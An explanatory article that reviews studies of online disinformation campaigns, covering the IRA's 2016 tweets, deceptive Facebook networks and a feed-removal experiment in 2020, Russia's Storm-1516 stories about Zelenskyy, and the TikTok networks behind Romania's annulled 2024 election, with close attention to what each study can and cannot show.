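*Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (Hendrix, 2023) summarises what Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, found about the Internet Research Agency (IRA). The IRA sent employees to the United States in mid-2014 to gather intelligence, and its staff posed as Americans on Facebook, Twitter and other platforms. At first they tried to undermine the US electoral system in general, but by early 2016 they were promoting Donald Trump and attacking Hillary Clinton.

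One IRA account pretended to be the Tennessee Republican Party and gained more than 150,000 followers. Members of Trump's family and campaign cited or retweeted it. American news outlets quoted IRA tweets as the reactions of real people. The IRA also organised rallies, including a protest in Houston in May 2016 where protesters and counter-protesters faced each other in the street.

Twitter estimated that only 9 percent of the IRA's tweets were related to the election, according to *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign* (2023). On Facebook, an estimated 126 million people may have seen content from the IRA over two years. That figure includes anyone who might have scrolled past a single post.

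### Matching survey answers to Twitter feeds

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, studied individual voters using a survey of nearly 1,500 American Twitter users. They had begun the survey for other reasons, before anyone knew about the IRA accounts. The participants answered questions about politics in April and October 2016, and after the election they reported whether and how they had voted.

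The participants had also shared their Twitter names. The researchers collected 1.2 billion tweets posted by the accounts these people followed in the eight months before the election, and checked them against Twitter's list of IRA accounts. They also counted retweets, which mattered because people were more likely to get an IRA post through someone they followed than by following an IRA account themselves.

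The study measures potential exposure, since Twitter has never told researchers who saw which tweet. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, told Hendrix that someone who follows ten accounts and logs in daily will see everything those accounts post, but someone who follows 10,000 and logs in once a month will see very little of it. The counts are therefore closer to a maximum for what people actually saw.

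In October 2016, the average participant could have seen about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, according to *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

But hardly anyone was close to this average. One percent of the participants, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the potential exposure, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. If exposure was equally concentrated in October, those 15 people could have seen an average of about 280 IRA posts a day each, and most of the other 1,485 could have seen about one every eleven days. Strong Republicans were potentially exposed to about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents.

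The researchers then compared changes in the views of participants who had some exposure with those of participants who had none, and tested whether more exposure went with more change. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and people's positions on issues, political polarisation or votes. For example, Clinton supporters with more exposure were no more likely to switch to Trump, choose a third party or stay at home.

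### How large an effect could the survey have missed?

A survey of 1,500 people can detect only fairly large differences. Suppose half of the participants had some exposure, and 5 percent of the other half changed their minds about whom to support. A simple comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if nearly 9 percent of the exposed half changed their minds. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which decided the 2016 election, by less than one percentage point each.

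The survey provides even less evidence about the people with the most exposure. If 5 percent of people normally change their minds, about a third of the 15 heaviest users would have had to change theirs before the survey was likely to distinguish the difference from chance.

The concentration of exposure is better evidence against a large effect, because posts can't directly persuade people who never see them. Suppose the tweets made 2 percent of the most exposed tenth of Twitter users switch from Clinton to Trump. This would be 0.2 percent of all users, and it would move the margin among users by 0.4 points, since each switch takes a vote from Clinton and gives it to Trump. If a quarter of voters used Twitter, the overall margin would move by 0.1 points, about half of Trump's lead in Michigan. Two percent is probably too high, because much of the exposure went to strong Republicans who were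 already likely to vote for Trump.

Differences between the groups could also hide an effect. People who follow hundreds of political accounts usually have firm opinions, so they may change their minds less than others. If IRA posts swayed some of them, the group might change its opinions about as often as everyone else, and the study would find no effect. Tucker acknowledged that the study could not test cause and effect directly. That would have required assigning people at random to follow the accounts before anyone knew they were fake.

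Other studies of the IRA mostly reached similar conclusions. Christopher Bail and colleagues compared Twitter users who had interacted with IRA accounts in late 2017 with users who hadn't. According to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), they found "no substantial effects" on political opinions, engagement with politics on Twitter, or how Democrats and Republicans felt about each other. *Analysis of Strategy and Spread of Russia-sponsored Content in the US* (2018) compared people's browsing before and after they saw an IRA advertisement. After seeing one, people did not read significantly more or less news, or visit more extreme news sites.

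*Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020), unlike Bail's survey, found significant differences in people's behaviour after contact with IRA accounts. It covered far more people than the 1,239 in Bail's survey and followed them for longer. Larger samples can detect smaller changes, so the results may be compatible. But people often encounter political accounts just as they are becoming more interested in politics, and that interest alone could change their behaviour.

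### The rest of the Russian campaign

Eady and colleagues studied only Twitter, and many more people may have seen IRA content on Facebook. The journalist Jack Holmes, quoted in a *Columbia Journalism Review* article on reactions to the study, compared it to studying "a minor stream to learn about the Mississippi River". The researchers had no similar data from Facebook.

The study also did not cover the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked during the campaign. These could have influenced voters through news coverage, even voters who never saw a Russian post. The same is true of IRA tweets that journalists quoted or people copied to Facebook. Tucker accepted that one well-placed tweet could have led to a major news story. He added that anyone who wants to show such an effect should compare that story with all the other news people saw during the campaign.

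Some commentators ignored these limits. The journalist Glenn Greenwald cited the study as support for his view that concern about Russian interference was a "deranged and unhinged" conspiracy theory. But the study starts from the premise that Russia did interfere, and Tucker told Hendrix that such interference threatens national security whether or not it works.

### Forty-nine networks in 2020

For the 2020 election, Meta gave a group of academics data on what appeared on its users' screens, as part of a joint project called the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Appel and colleagues used these data to study 49 deceptive online networks that Meta had removed. They counted a Facebook post as seen if it was visible for more than a quarter of a second.

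Between late June 2020 and mid-February 2021, the networks reached about 37 million adults on Facebook in the United States, or 15 percent of its active adult users there. They also reached 3 million on Instagram, some of whom may be the same people. These are minimum figures, because Meta may have missed some networks and did not keep all the data on others, and because the researchers left out comments, which some networks used heavily.

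The largest network of deceptive accounts was American, not Russian. Rally Forge, a marketing firm working for the conservative organisation Turning Point USA, reached 13.4 million viewers on Facebook with fake profiles that impersonated ordinary citizens from a wide range of backgrounds. The two networks that Meta linked to Russia's IRA reached fewer than 20,000 people between them.

Of the 49 networks, 36 existed to make money, and political posts helped them attract clicks. A group in Kosovo took over a comedy page and used six fake accounts to post memes and links to websites that copied Fox News. It reached about 10 million people. This group, Rally Forge and one other profit-seeking network accounted for more than 70 percent of all the people reached. Eight networks reached fewer than 1,000 people each on Facebook.

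The successful networks relied on other people to spread their posts. Rally Forge's own accounts reached only 1.3 million people on Facebook, but 13 million saw its posts because someone outside the network had reshared them. Across all the networks, fewer than 6 percent of Facebook viewers reshared anything, but that was still about two million people, most of whom probably did not know who was behind the posts.

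Resharing also makes the deception harder to notice, because the post comes from a friend or a familiar group. Jennifer Pan, one of the researchers, suggested in *Is that political post real—or a money-making scam?* (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences) that people might behave differently if they knew a post was clickbait from a business. Nobody has tested this for the 2020 networks.

In the 41 days before the election, posts from the deceptive networks made up, on average, 0.3 percent of the political content that the study's exposed participants saw. Only about one participant in a hundred had a share of 3 percent or more. The participants were volunteers, and relatively few were over 65 or leaned Republican. The networks' audience tended to be older and more conservative than the participants, so the share could have been somewhat higher among viewers in general.

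Over the whole period of almost eight months, the most exposed 1 percent of Facebook users, about 2.5 million people, accounted for 55 percent of the published total of 175 million views. That works out to about 38 posts each, or roughly one every six days. The other 34 million people reached saw about two each.

### Comparing exposed people with similar people

Appel and colleagues also compared people who saw the posts with those who didn't. They had survey answers and Facebook data from nearly 73,000 volunteers, but only two networks had reached at least 500 of them in the weeks before the election. Both were profit-seeking, one from Kosovo and the other from North Macedonia. The analysis therefore covers neither Rally Forge nor any network run by a foreign government.

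Before any adjustment, people who had seen or engaged with the posts were worse at telling true information from false, and more of the news they clicked on was partisan. But they also tended to be older and more conservative, and to trust the media less. To account for these differences, the researchers used entropy balancing, which gives some unexposed people more weight than others until the two groups match, on average, on these traits.

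Suppose that 60 percent of exposed people are over 45, compared with 40 percent of unexposed people. Suppose also that 30 percent of people over 45 and 20 percent of younger people doubt the election result, whether or not they saw the posts. Then 26 percent of the exposed group would doubt the result, compared with 24 percent of the unexposed group. If each older person in the unexposed group counts as 1.5 people and each younger person as two thirds of a person, that group also becomes 60 percent older. Its rate of doubt rises to 26 percent, and the apparent effect of the posts disappears.

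The real data showed much the same pattern, though the researchers matched the groups on many more characteristics. Of the 12 estimates that remained, 10 were not statistically significant. The other two are hard to interpret, as the estimates for belief that the election was legitimate show. In the table, a positive number means the group believed in the election's legitimacy more than similar people did.

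| Network | People who saw its posts | People who engaged with its posts |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | +0.003 (not significant) | +0.032 (not significant) |
| North Macedonia | −0.040 (just short of significance) | +0.067 (significant) |

People who engaged with the North Macedonian posts had more confidence in the election than similar people who did not, the opposite of what one would expect if the posts had damaged confidence. This is probably due to chance or to a difference between the groups that the researchers did not measure. The other significant result linked engagement with the Kosovo network to slightly more partisan news clicks.

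Appel and colleagues found that even a fairly weak unmeasured difference could change their estimates, so the estimates don't settle whether the posts had any effect. But the analysis shows that the original gaps were mostly due to who saw the posts.

### Removing posts from real feeds

Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment that randomly assigns what people see. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, run on both platforms as part of the same project with Meta. It defines "untrustworthy sources" as pages, groups, websites and Instagram accounts with at least two misinformation strikes, which Meta based on outside fact-checkers' ratings.

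The researchers first measured how often all adult US users saw content from these sources. That content made up 1.1 percent of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1 percent on Instagram. Exposure was again uneven, though much less so than exposure to the IRA's tweets.

| Content | Most exposed users | Their share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| IRA posts on Twitter, 2016 (potential exposure) | 1% | 70% |
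| Deceptive networks on Instagram, 2020 | 1% | 96% |
| Deceptive networks on Facebook, 2020 | 1% | 55% |
| Untrustworthy sources on Instagram, 2020 | 11% | 80% |
| Untrustworthy sources on Facebook, 2020 | 23% | 80% |

On Facebook, 23 percent of users is 53 million accounts, a large group. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), most of the exposure came from sources people had chosen to follow.

Nearly 16,000 people agreed to take part in the experiment. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, half of them had posts from untrustworthy sources filtered out of the feeds that the researchers could change. This reduced exposure in those feeds by about 70 percent. Total views of such posts fell less, from 5.6 to 2.6 a day on Facebook and from 22.9 to 10.6 on Instagram, probably because people could still find them in other ways, such as by visiting a page.

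The researchers chose ten outcomes for each platform in advance, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarisation, trust in the media and attitudes to the election. They found no statistically significant effect on any of them. They also found none among people who had seen the most content from these sources before the experiment, although the estimates for this smaller group are less precise.

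This is much stronger evidence than a survey, but it also can't detect very small effects. Even if all 16,000 people had been on one platform, a simple comparison would have had only an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 2 percentage points in a belief that half of them held. The researchers analysed Facebook and Instagram separately, which makes each result less precise, though adjusting for people's earlier answers can recover some of that precision.

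### Objections to the experiment

Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies how misinformation spreads online, calls the experiment "good science" in an article republished by his university, the University of Technology Sydney. But he thinks social media companies could use it to justify doing less about falsehoods, and he raises several objections.

Fact-checkers catch only some of the sources that post falsehoods. They published about 300 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020, and software then applied such verdicts to other posts with the same claims. Any source with fewer than two strikes counted as trustworthy. The missed sources are a serious problem for the claim that exposure was rare, and unflagged misleading content about vaccines may have mattered far more than flagged content. Both groups in the experiment also continued to see falsehoods from these sources.

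The limitation is even greater for deceptive accounts. Rizoiu notes that operators of state-backed accounts often replace them before they collect any strikes. A network that posts opinions under false names may also never break a rule against falsehoods. The experiment tested the effect of showing people less from known repeat offenders, which can include pages run openly by real people, but not the effect of removing fake accounts from people's feeds.

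He also points out that Meta introduced 63 emergency measures from about early November 2020 to slow the spread of falsehoods. The comparison group therefore wasn't using Facebook as it normally works. By one estimate, the measures reduced the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24 percent. This probably did not hide a large effect. The experiment had already run for about six weeks by then, and even if the measures had reduced exposure by 24 percent throughout, the researchers would have removed about four Facebook posts a day without them, instead of three.

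A better objection is that the change was small and brief. The average participant saw about 250 posts a day, so removing three is not much, and three months is short compared with the years over which people form political attitudes. Someone who came to believe in 2018 that elections are rigged won't necessarily stop believing it because a few posts disappear in 2020. The experiment tested whether removing posts changes people's minds, but not whether years of seeing them had already done so.

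Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues write that the treatment, which they say a platform could feasibly adopt, is "unlikely to have immediate effects" on beliefs. A realistic dose is the right one to test for a platform deciding whether to remove such posts. They also say that their results offer little guidance on what would happen if a platform stopped fact-checking altogether, as Meta did in the United States in 2025, and warn that exposure could then increase considerably.

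The participants were volunteers, and people who let researchers change their feeds may differ from those who refuse. Random assignment makes the comparison between the volunteers fair, but it doesn't tell us how everyone else would have reacted. People who distrust both researchers and Facebook may be especially unlikely to sign up, and they may also be among the most likely to believe that an election was stolen.

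Finally, Meta had a large role in a study of its own products. It paid for recruitment and data collection, its systems produced the measurements, and 12 of the 30 authors were current or former employees. However, the academics who led the work took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block publication. The team also registered its outcomes in advance, which made it harder to report only convenient results. But an outside evaluator of the project called this arrangement "independence by permission", because researchers could study only what Meta let them see. Appel and colleagues had the same difficulty. They repeatedly asked Meta for details of how it decided which accounts belonged to a network, but received only a limited explanation.

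In a University of Warsaw article, Magdalena Wojcieszak, who worked on the experiment, argues that fears of "misinformation filter bubbles" are not entirely accurate, because most people see little political content and those who see falsehoods already hold strong views. Her argument goes further than the experiment's results alone allow. It fits the average user well, but among the most exposed 2.5 percent of Facebook users (nearly six million accounts), untrustworthy sources supplied about 60 percent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. "Bubble" seems a fair description of what those users saw.

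### What the evidence rules out

These studies make it unlikely that deceptive posts directly changed the minds of large numbers of Americans during either campaign. Most people saw few or none, those who saw the most often already agreed with them, and the one randomised experiment among them found no effect from removing a related kind of content. Other large studies support this conclusion. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with more than 60,000 people, removing political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election. They detected no effect on polarisation, turnout or other outcomes. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) tracked people's internet use and found no significant link between using any of four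 platforms and becoming worse at telling true claims from false ones.

The evidence does not rule out small effects that could decide a close election, or effects on a few people who then influence others. For instance, a survey of 1,500 people would almost certainly miss everyone who went to the Houston protest, even though fake accounts had helped bring hostile groups there.

All of these studies also compare individuals, so they can miss changes that affect everyone. If deceptive accounts make a whole platform angrier, people who never see their posts will still encounter the anger, and comparing exposed and unexposed people will understate the harm. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, similarly argues that people learn what to post from which messages ranking algorithms reward, which changes what is available to all users.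 Deceptive accounts may also change what people talk about, as invented stories about Ukraine's president did.

### Trust and accepting defeat

An election is a form of cooperation because the losing side gives up power it might have tried to keep. People are more willing to do this if they think the count was honest and expect their opponents to do the same after a loss. The studies measured some of these beliefs. Allcott and colleagues found that removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on whether people saw the 2020 election as legitimate, but most such advertisements come openly from campaigns. The only estimates for deceptive networks are those for Kosovo and North Macedonia, which are inconclusive.

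There is less evidence on trust between political groups. Questions about polarisation cover part of it, and Bail and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans how they felt about each other. But people can dislike the other party and still work with its supporters. None of the studies observed whether people became less willing to compromise, keep an agreement with opponents or accept a defeat.

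These studies also mostly measured people's own views, but fake accounts can mislead people about what others think. Someone who sees hundreds of angry messages from invented Republicans may keep the same opinions about taxes and immigration but conclude that Republicans are more hostile than they are. In the cooperation games, changing what players expected from others was enough to change how much they gave. Appel and colleagues list the effect of deceptive networks on public perceptions among the topics that still need research.

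The discovery of a deceptive campaign could do more damage than its posts. Gregory Eady told the University of Copenhagen that the Russian campaign may have harmed the integrity of the election "by convincing Americans that Russian meddling on social media was indeed successful". Tucker told Hendrix, in what he called speculation, that four years of hearing that a few people in St Petersburg had swung an election may have made it easier for Americans to believe Trump's unsupported claim that the 2020 election was stolen. The survey couldn't test this because its last round took place shortly after the 2016 election, before most of the news coverage of the Russian accounts.

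## Invented stories about Ukraine's president

The studies of the 2016 and 2020 elections mainly measured changes in people's beliefs and votes, and found no clear effects. But a campaign can also change what people talk about. Researchers at Clemson University measured this effect for Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invents news stories and gets other people to spread them. In many of these stories, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and his wife, Olena Zelenska, spend Western aid on luxuries.

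### How the campaign launders a story

The Clemson researchers call the method narrative laundering because, as with money laundering, the aim is to hide where something came from. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, follow one story, that Zelenska had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York, through three stages:

1. In placement, someone publishes the story for the first time. On 30 September 2023, a YouTube account with no other videos posted a clip of a woman who said she had served Zelenska at Cartier and lost her job over it. She briefly showed a receipt. An Italian news site later found that she was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg who had never worked for Cartier.
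2. In layering, the story passes through outlets and accounts that make it look better sourced. News sites in Africa published it two days later, and one of them, The Nation in Nigeria, listed it with its sponsored content. More than three dozen Russian outlets then cited The Nation. A new X account also sent the story to right-leaning influencers, one of whom got nearly 750,000 views for it.
3. In integration, people who don't know the source repeat the story. They shared it in English more than 20,000 times on X alone.

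By the third stage, readers might see a report from a Nigerian news site and not know that its only source was an anonymous video.

The campaign also pays people who already have an audience. According to Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025), the owner of one X account admitted receiving $100 to post a fake video of Haitians voting illegally in the United States. Some stories also borrow real details. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that one about yachts involved two brothers whose real ties to Zelenskyy it had reported in its coverage of offshore finance.

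### Who runs Storm-1516

Investigators agree that the campaign is Russian, but they are less sure who gives the orders. One of the sites that carried the Cartier story was DC Weekly, a fake American news site. Linvill and Warren found that it had once shared a server address with websites linked to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. VIGINUM (2025), a French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, used public evidence to examine 77 of the campaign's operations. It confirmed that Dougan and other people close to the Russian government had taken part.

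The *Washington Post* reported, based on documents from a European intelligence service, that an officer of Russian military intelligence (the GRU) had funded and coordinated the campaign. VIGINUM could not confirm this, according to Facta. In December 2025, Germany's foreign ministry said Russia had used Storm-1516 to try to influence that year's German election, according to *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged election interference and cyberattacks* (Issel and Blackburn, 2025).

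Leaked messages provide the most direct link to the Kremlin. According to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, an official in Russia's Presidential Administration sent a contact the Storm-1516 team's own report on its "Zelenskyy corruption" campaign. The contact probably had ties to the GRU, whose exact role is unclear.

### Counting yachts and jewellery

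To measure the campaign's effect on public discussion, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, studied 11 stories released between July 2023 and December 2024. Each described an extravagant purchase, such as a Bugatti sports car or a French vineyard. Before the stories appeared, almost nobody mentioned Zelenskyy together with words like "Cartier" or "Bugatti", and people could hardly discuss the stories without using them. The researchers could therefore track a story by counting posts on X, with no need to read them all. For each week, they calculated:

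share = (posts with Zelenskyy's or Zelenska's name and the story's keywords) / (all posts with either name)

They then compared this share's average over the four weeks before a story's release with the share in the first week after it and in the following four weeks.

For example, X users mentioned the couple about 75,000 times a day on average, or 525,000 times a week. Suppose 250 of these posts a week contained a story's keywords before its release, and 40,150 did in the week after. Their share would rise from 0.05 percent to 7.65 percent, or by 7.6 percentage points, which is the average increase the researchers found for the 11 stories. Darren Linvill rounds it to 8 percent in an interview with Tech Policy Press (Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*).

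The team also used a language model to label a random sample of 40,000 posts by whether they accused the Zelenskyys of corruption. The share of posts making such accusations would have stayed the same if people who already made them had just switched to a new example. A third measure used Google's index of how often people search for a term. The table gives each measure's starting level and its change in percentage points.

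| Period | Posts with story keywords | Posts alleging corruption | Searches with story keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | Under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| First week | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| Second week | +0.9 | −0.6 (not significant) | +2.5 |
| Third week | +1.6 (not significant) | −0.6 (not significant) | +0.8 |

In a week with 525,000 posts, the number alleging corruption would rise from about 54,000 to 89,000. This increase is almost as large as the number of posts about the story, so the stories seem to have added to other accusations rather than replaced them.

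The rise in accusations was gone by the second week. Over the whole 18 months, the 11 stories raised the average share of posts alleging corruption only from roughly 10 to 11 percent. Warren and colleagues argue that the campaign sustains its influence by releasing new stories, about one a week across all its topics. They estimate that the campaign influenced 7 to 10 percent of the discussion of its targets throughout the period, if its other stories were as effective as these 11.

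That estimate is probably too high. Researchers are less likely to notice a story that almost nobody shares, so the known stories may be the more successful ones. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) also reports that Russian contractors' leaked correspondence showed "more failures than successes", although it covers a wider set of operations.

### What else could explain the numbers

The increase in story keywords is strong evidence that the campaign changed the conversation, because it is hard to explain otherwise why thousands of people would suddenly mention Zelenskyy and Cartier together. The increase in corruption claims is less conclusive. If the campaign tends to release stories when aid to Ukraine is already in the news, some of that increase would have happened anyway. The before-and-after comparison can't separate the campaign's effect from the effect of the news, and accusations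 also surged in some weeks when no story came out.

A story's share of the discussion also depends on how much else people are posting. Zelenskyy's name appeared in about 15,000 posts on the quietest day and 570,000 on the busiest. A story that prompted 4,000 posts would make up 27 percent of the discussion on the quietest day and 0.7 percent on the busiest. This matters for the more dramatic figures, such as Linvill and Warren's (2025) claim in *Ukraine* that the stories accounted for up to a third of the conversation on particularly successful days.

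The keyword count includes posts that debunk or mock a story as well as posts that spread it. The labelled posts help separate these. Over the whole period, 10.3 percent of them supported the idea that the Zelenskyys were corrupt, and only 0.3 percent fact-checked it. But the model had no label for mockery and was given only the text of each post, without the images or the rest of the conversation. It could easily have classified a sarcastic post about the president's new Bugatti as an accusation.

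The researchers checked the model against human judgements of 299 posts. When the model labelled a post as alleging corruption, people agreed 87 percent of the time, so sarcasm probably doesn't explain most of the result. But it missed 42 percent of the posts that people considered accusations. If the model recognised stories about a yacht more reliably than vague remarks about where the money goes, it would have overstated the increase.

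Searches are even harder to interpret. They are good evidence that a story got attention, but someone who types "Zelenskyy yacht" into Google may believe the story or may be trying to check it.

Bots could also have inflated the count of posts. Warren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 20% of accounts with the fewest followers, and found similar or larger effects. This is a weak test because followers can be fake too. The X account that pushed the Cartier story had 306 followers, all empty accounts. The rise in Google searches is more reassuring, and VIGINUM also found no widespread use of bot networks to spread the stories. Bots would matter less for the researchers' main argument, since a politician who reads the posts may not be able to recognise bots either.

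### How talk could change a decision

Warren and colleagues argue that a campaign can change policy without changing anyone's beliefs. People can attend to only a few issues at a time, so time spent arguing about jewellery leaves less for discussing whether the aid is working. Research on "agenda setting" has long found that news coverage influences which issues, and which aspects of them, people consider important.

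The second part of the argument is that false stories can lead a group to worse decisions by misleading politicians about what voters want. Suppose 60 percent of a senator's voters support aid to Ukraine and 40 percent oppose it. A false story changes nobody's mind, but it gives the opponents something to post about, and for a week they write three quarters of the messages she sees. If she mistakes those messages for public opinion, she may vote against aid that most of her voters want.

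A campaign could plausibly do harm this way, and studies that compare the beliefs of exposed and unexposed voters would not detect it. MediaWell's *On Digital Disinformation and Democratic Myths* makes a related argument, that online disinformation can damage democracy by weakening the norms that restrain politicians, even if it persuades few voters.

But Warren and colleagues did not measure whether any politician misjudged public opinion or changed a vote. They cite a study of Twitter which found that legislators tend to follow the public, especially their own supporters, in choosing which topics to discuss. Politicians can take up a topic their supporters raise without misjudging what those supporters want.

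The change on X would also be hard to notice. Of 100 random posts about Zelenskyy, about 17 would allege corruption in the week after a release, compared with 10 in a normal week. Politicians whose supporters already distrust Ukraine may see a larger change, because the Cartier story spread mostly among people inclined to believe it, but the researchers did not measure the change separately for different political groups.

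Corruption is a legitimate concern for a country sending billions of dollars in aid, and discussing it could lead to better safeguards, so more talk about corruption doesn't necessarily make a decision worse. The invented purchases are harmful because they give people false evidence about how serious the problem is and who is responsible.

### The yacht story in Congress

In the best-documented case of American politicians repeating one of these stories, a false report claimed in November 2023 that Zelenskyy's associates had bought two yachts for $75 million with money stolen from military aid (Meduza, *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*). The sales documents appear to be forged, and the brokers said both yachts were still for sale.

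Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, soon linked to the story on X and wrote that anyone who voted to fund Ukraine was funding "the most corrupt money scheme of any foreign war". Fact-checkers had debunked the story by 1 December, according to the source list in Swann's *Did Volodymyr Zelenskyy use US aid to buy yachts?* Later that month, JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, asked in an interview why Americans should accept cuts to Social Security, adding, "So that one of Zelenskyy's ministers can buy a bigger yacht?"

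Vance later told Spectrum News (2024) that he had been talking about Ukrainian corruption in general, and denied that Russian propaganda had swayed him. He had probably come across the story, since he used a yacht as his example so soon after it spread, but that doesn't show that it changed his position. A politician who opposes aid has good reason to repeat any story that supports his case, and would probably have found another example.

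Some Republicans thought the wider effect was serious. Mike Turner, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said that colleagues had repeated Russian messages on the House floor, according to VOA (2024). Another Republican, Max Miller, blamed Russian disinformation for dividing the party and delaying a vote on $61 billion in aid. Both men were well placed to hear what their colleagues said, but they also supported the aid, which gave them a reason to discredit its opponents.

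The House passed the package in April 2024, although most Republicans voted against it. Warren and colleagues point out that support for Ukraine has fallen among Republican-leaning Americans but not among Democrats. This decline fits the campaign's aims, but Republican leaders were also arguing against the aid. If Miller was right about the delay, the disinformation harmed a country at war, but nobody has tested whether the vote would have come sooner without it.

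## Romania's annulled presidential election

Romanian judges annulled a presidential election because of a suspected online campaign. There is good evidence that TikTok accounts worked together to promote the candidate who came first, but the judges did not estimate how many votes this changed.

### From first place to annulment

The top two candidates in the first round of Romania's presidential election go through to a run-off. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, an independent who opposed Western support for Ukraine, came first with almost 23 percent of the vote. The result was so unexpected that people searched Google for his name nearly two million times that night, according to DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024). Elena Lasconi of USR, a centre-right opposition party, came second with 19.2 percent. The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu of the Social Democratic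 Party, missed the run-off by fewer than 3,000 votes.

The Constitutional Court ordered a recount. Romania Insider reported that USR objected and that the leader of its deputies called the vote "the cleanest in recent years". On 2 December the court upheld the result. Two days later, the president declassified notes in which the interior ministry and the intelligence services alleged that Georgescu had benefited from covert, coordinated and paid promotion on social media. They also alleged cyberattacks, probably by a foreign state. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously annulled the entire election and ordered a new one.

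*Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's reasons. Online material promoting one candidate lacked the labels Romanian law requires on election advertising. He had declared a campaign budget of zero, which contradicted the notes. The court also found that his campaign had misused platforms' algorithms and that platforms had given him preferential treatment. It concluded that this had misinformed voters and denied the other candidates an equal chance. The summary uses the phrase "vote rigging", but everything it describes happened during the campaign rather than at the count.

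The new election took place in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing again, and the Constitutional Court had upheld the ban. George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, won the first round with 41 percent, but Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the run-off by about 54 percent to 46.

### Evidence that accounts worked together

TikTok can see technical data that outsiders can't, such as where people operate accounts from. TikTok (2024) at first reported that it had found no evidence of a covert operation around the presidential election, but in updates that began on 6 December it described several networks it had removed. The table lists those that promoted a party or politician. The follower count for the largest network comes from VSquare, an investigative news site that read TikTok's later report.

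| Accounts | Followers in total | Operated from | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,217 | 70,800 | Turkey (the first 4,453 found) | AUR and, to a smaller extent, Georgescu |
| 78 | 1,781 | Romania | Georgescu |
| 68 | 2 | Moldova | The Social Democratic Party |
| 21 | 123 | Romania | Nicolae Ciucă and his National Liberal Party |
| 12 | 1,704 | Romania | Mircea Geoană, an independent |

Georgescu was therefore not the only candidate with fake supporters, though he and AUR had by far the most. The largest network posted comments under invented identities and hardly any videos. Its accounts averaged fewer than three followers each, but follower counts are a poor measure of how many people saw the comments, because anyone who watches a popular video can read the comments below it. A few hundred fake accounts praising a candidate there could create a false impression of consensus. Comments might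 also lead recommendation software to treat a video as popular, which is one of the risks the European Commission is investigating.

TikTok had a reason to make these networks look small, since regulators were asking whether it had failed to stop them. Outside monitors found accounts with larger followings. Democracy Reporting International's *Skirting the Rules* describes how its researchers reported suspicious pro-Georgescu accounts to TikTok, which removed 41 of them. On 3 December the researchers found another 48 that seemed to impersonate him or looked inauthentic in other ways. Several had gained thousands of followers within days, and one had 10,400, almost six times the combined following of the 78 accounts in the network that TikTok had found promoting him from Romania. Some of those followers may have been fake too. Outsiders can also misjudge accounts, as the disputes over bot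 detection show, but TikTok's removal of 41 accounts supports the monitors' judgement.

TikTok also said it removed more than 7 million fake likes and 11 million fake followers in Romania between September and early December. These totals cover the whole platform, so they would include fake followers that a singer or a shop had bought.

### Who was behind them?

In December 2024, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen referred to "serious indications" that foreign actors had used TikTok to interfere in the election, according to The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024). *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, published by the Polish research institute PISM, goes further and calls the case "proof" that Russia is able and willing to interfere in Western democracies, but it describes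 Georgescu's campaign as only "possibly supported by Russia". Russia denied any involvement.

Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, read the declassified notes and told Brussels Signal (2025) that they contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference". Intelligence services often withhold evidence to protect their sources, so they may have known more than they published. But when the court ruled, the published evidence of Russian interference was much weaker than the evidence that accounts had worked together. Dobrescu's summary of the ruling doesn't mention any foreign state.

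TikTok's findings point at least partly to people inside Romania. In its first update, TikTok said the networks it had found targeting the election were small and domestic, including the only one that focused on Georgescu. It had also removed 11 accounts targeting Romanians and Moldovans that it believed were connected to Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, but it did not link them to Georgescu's campaign.

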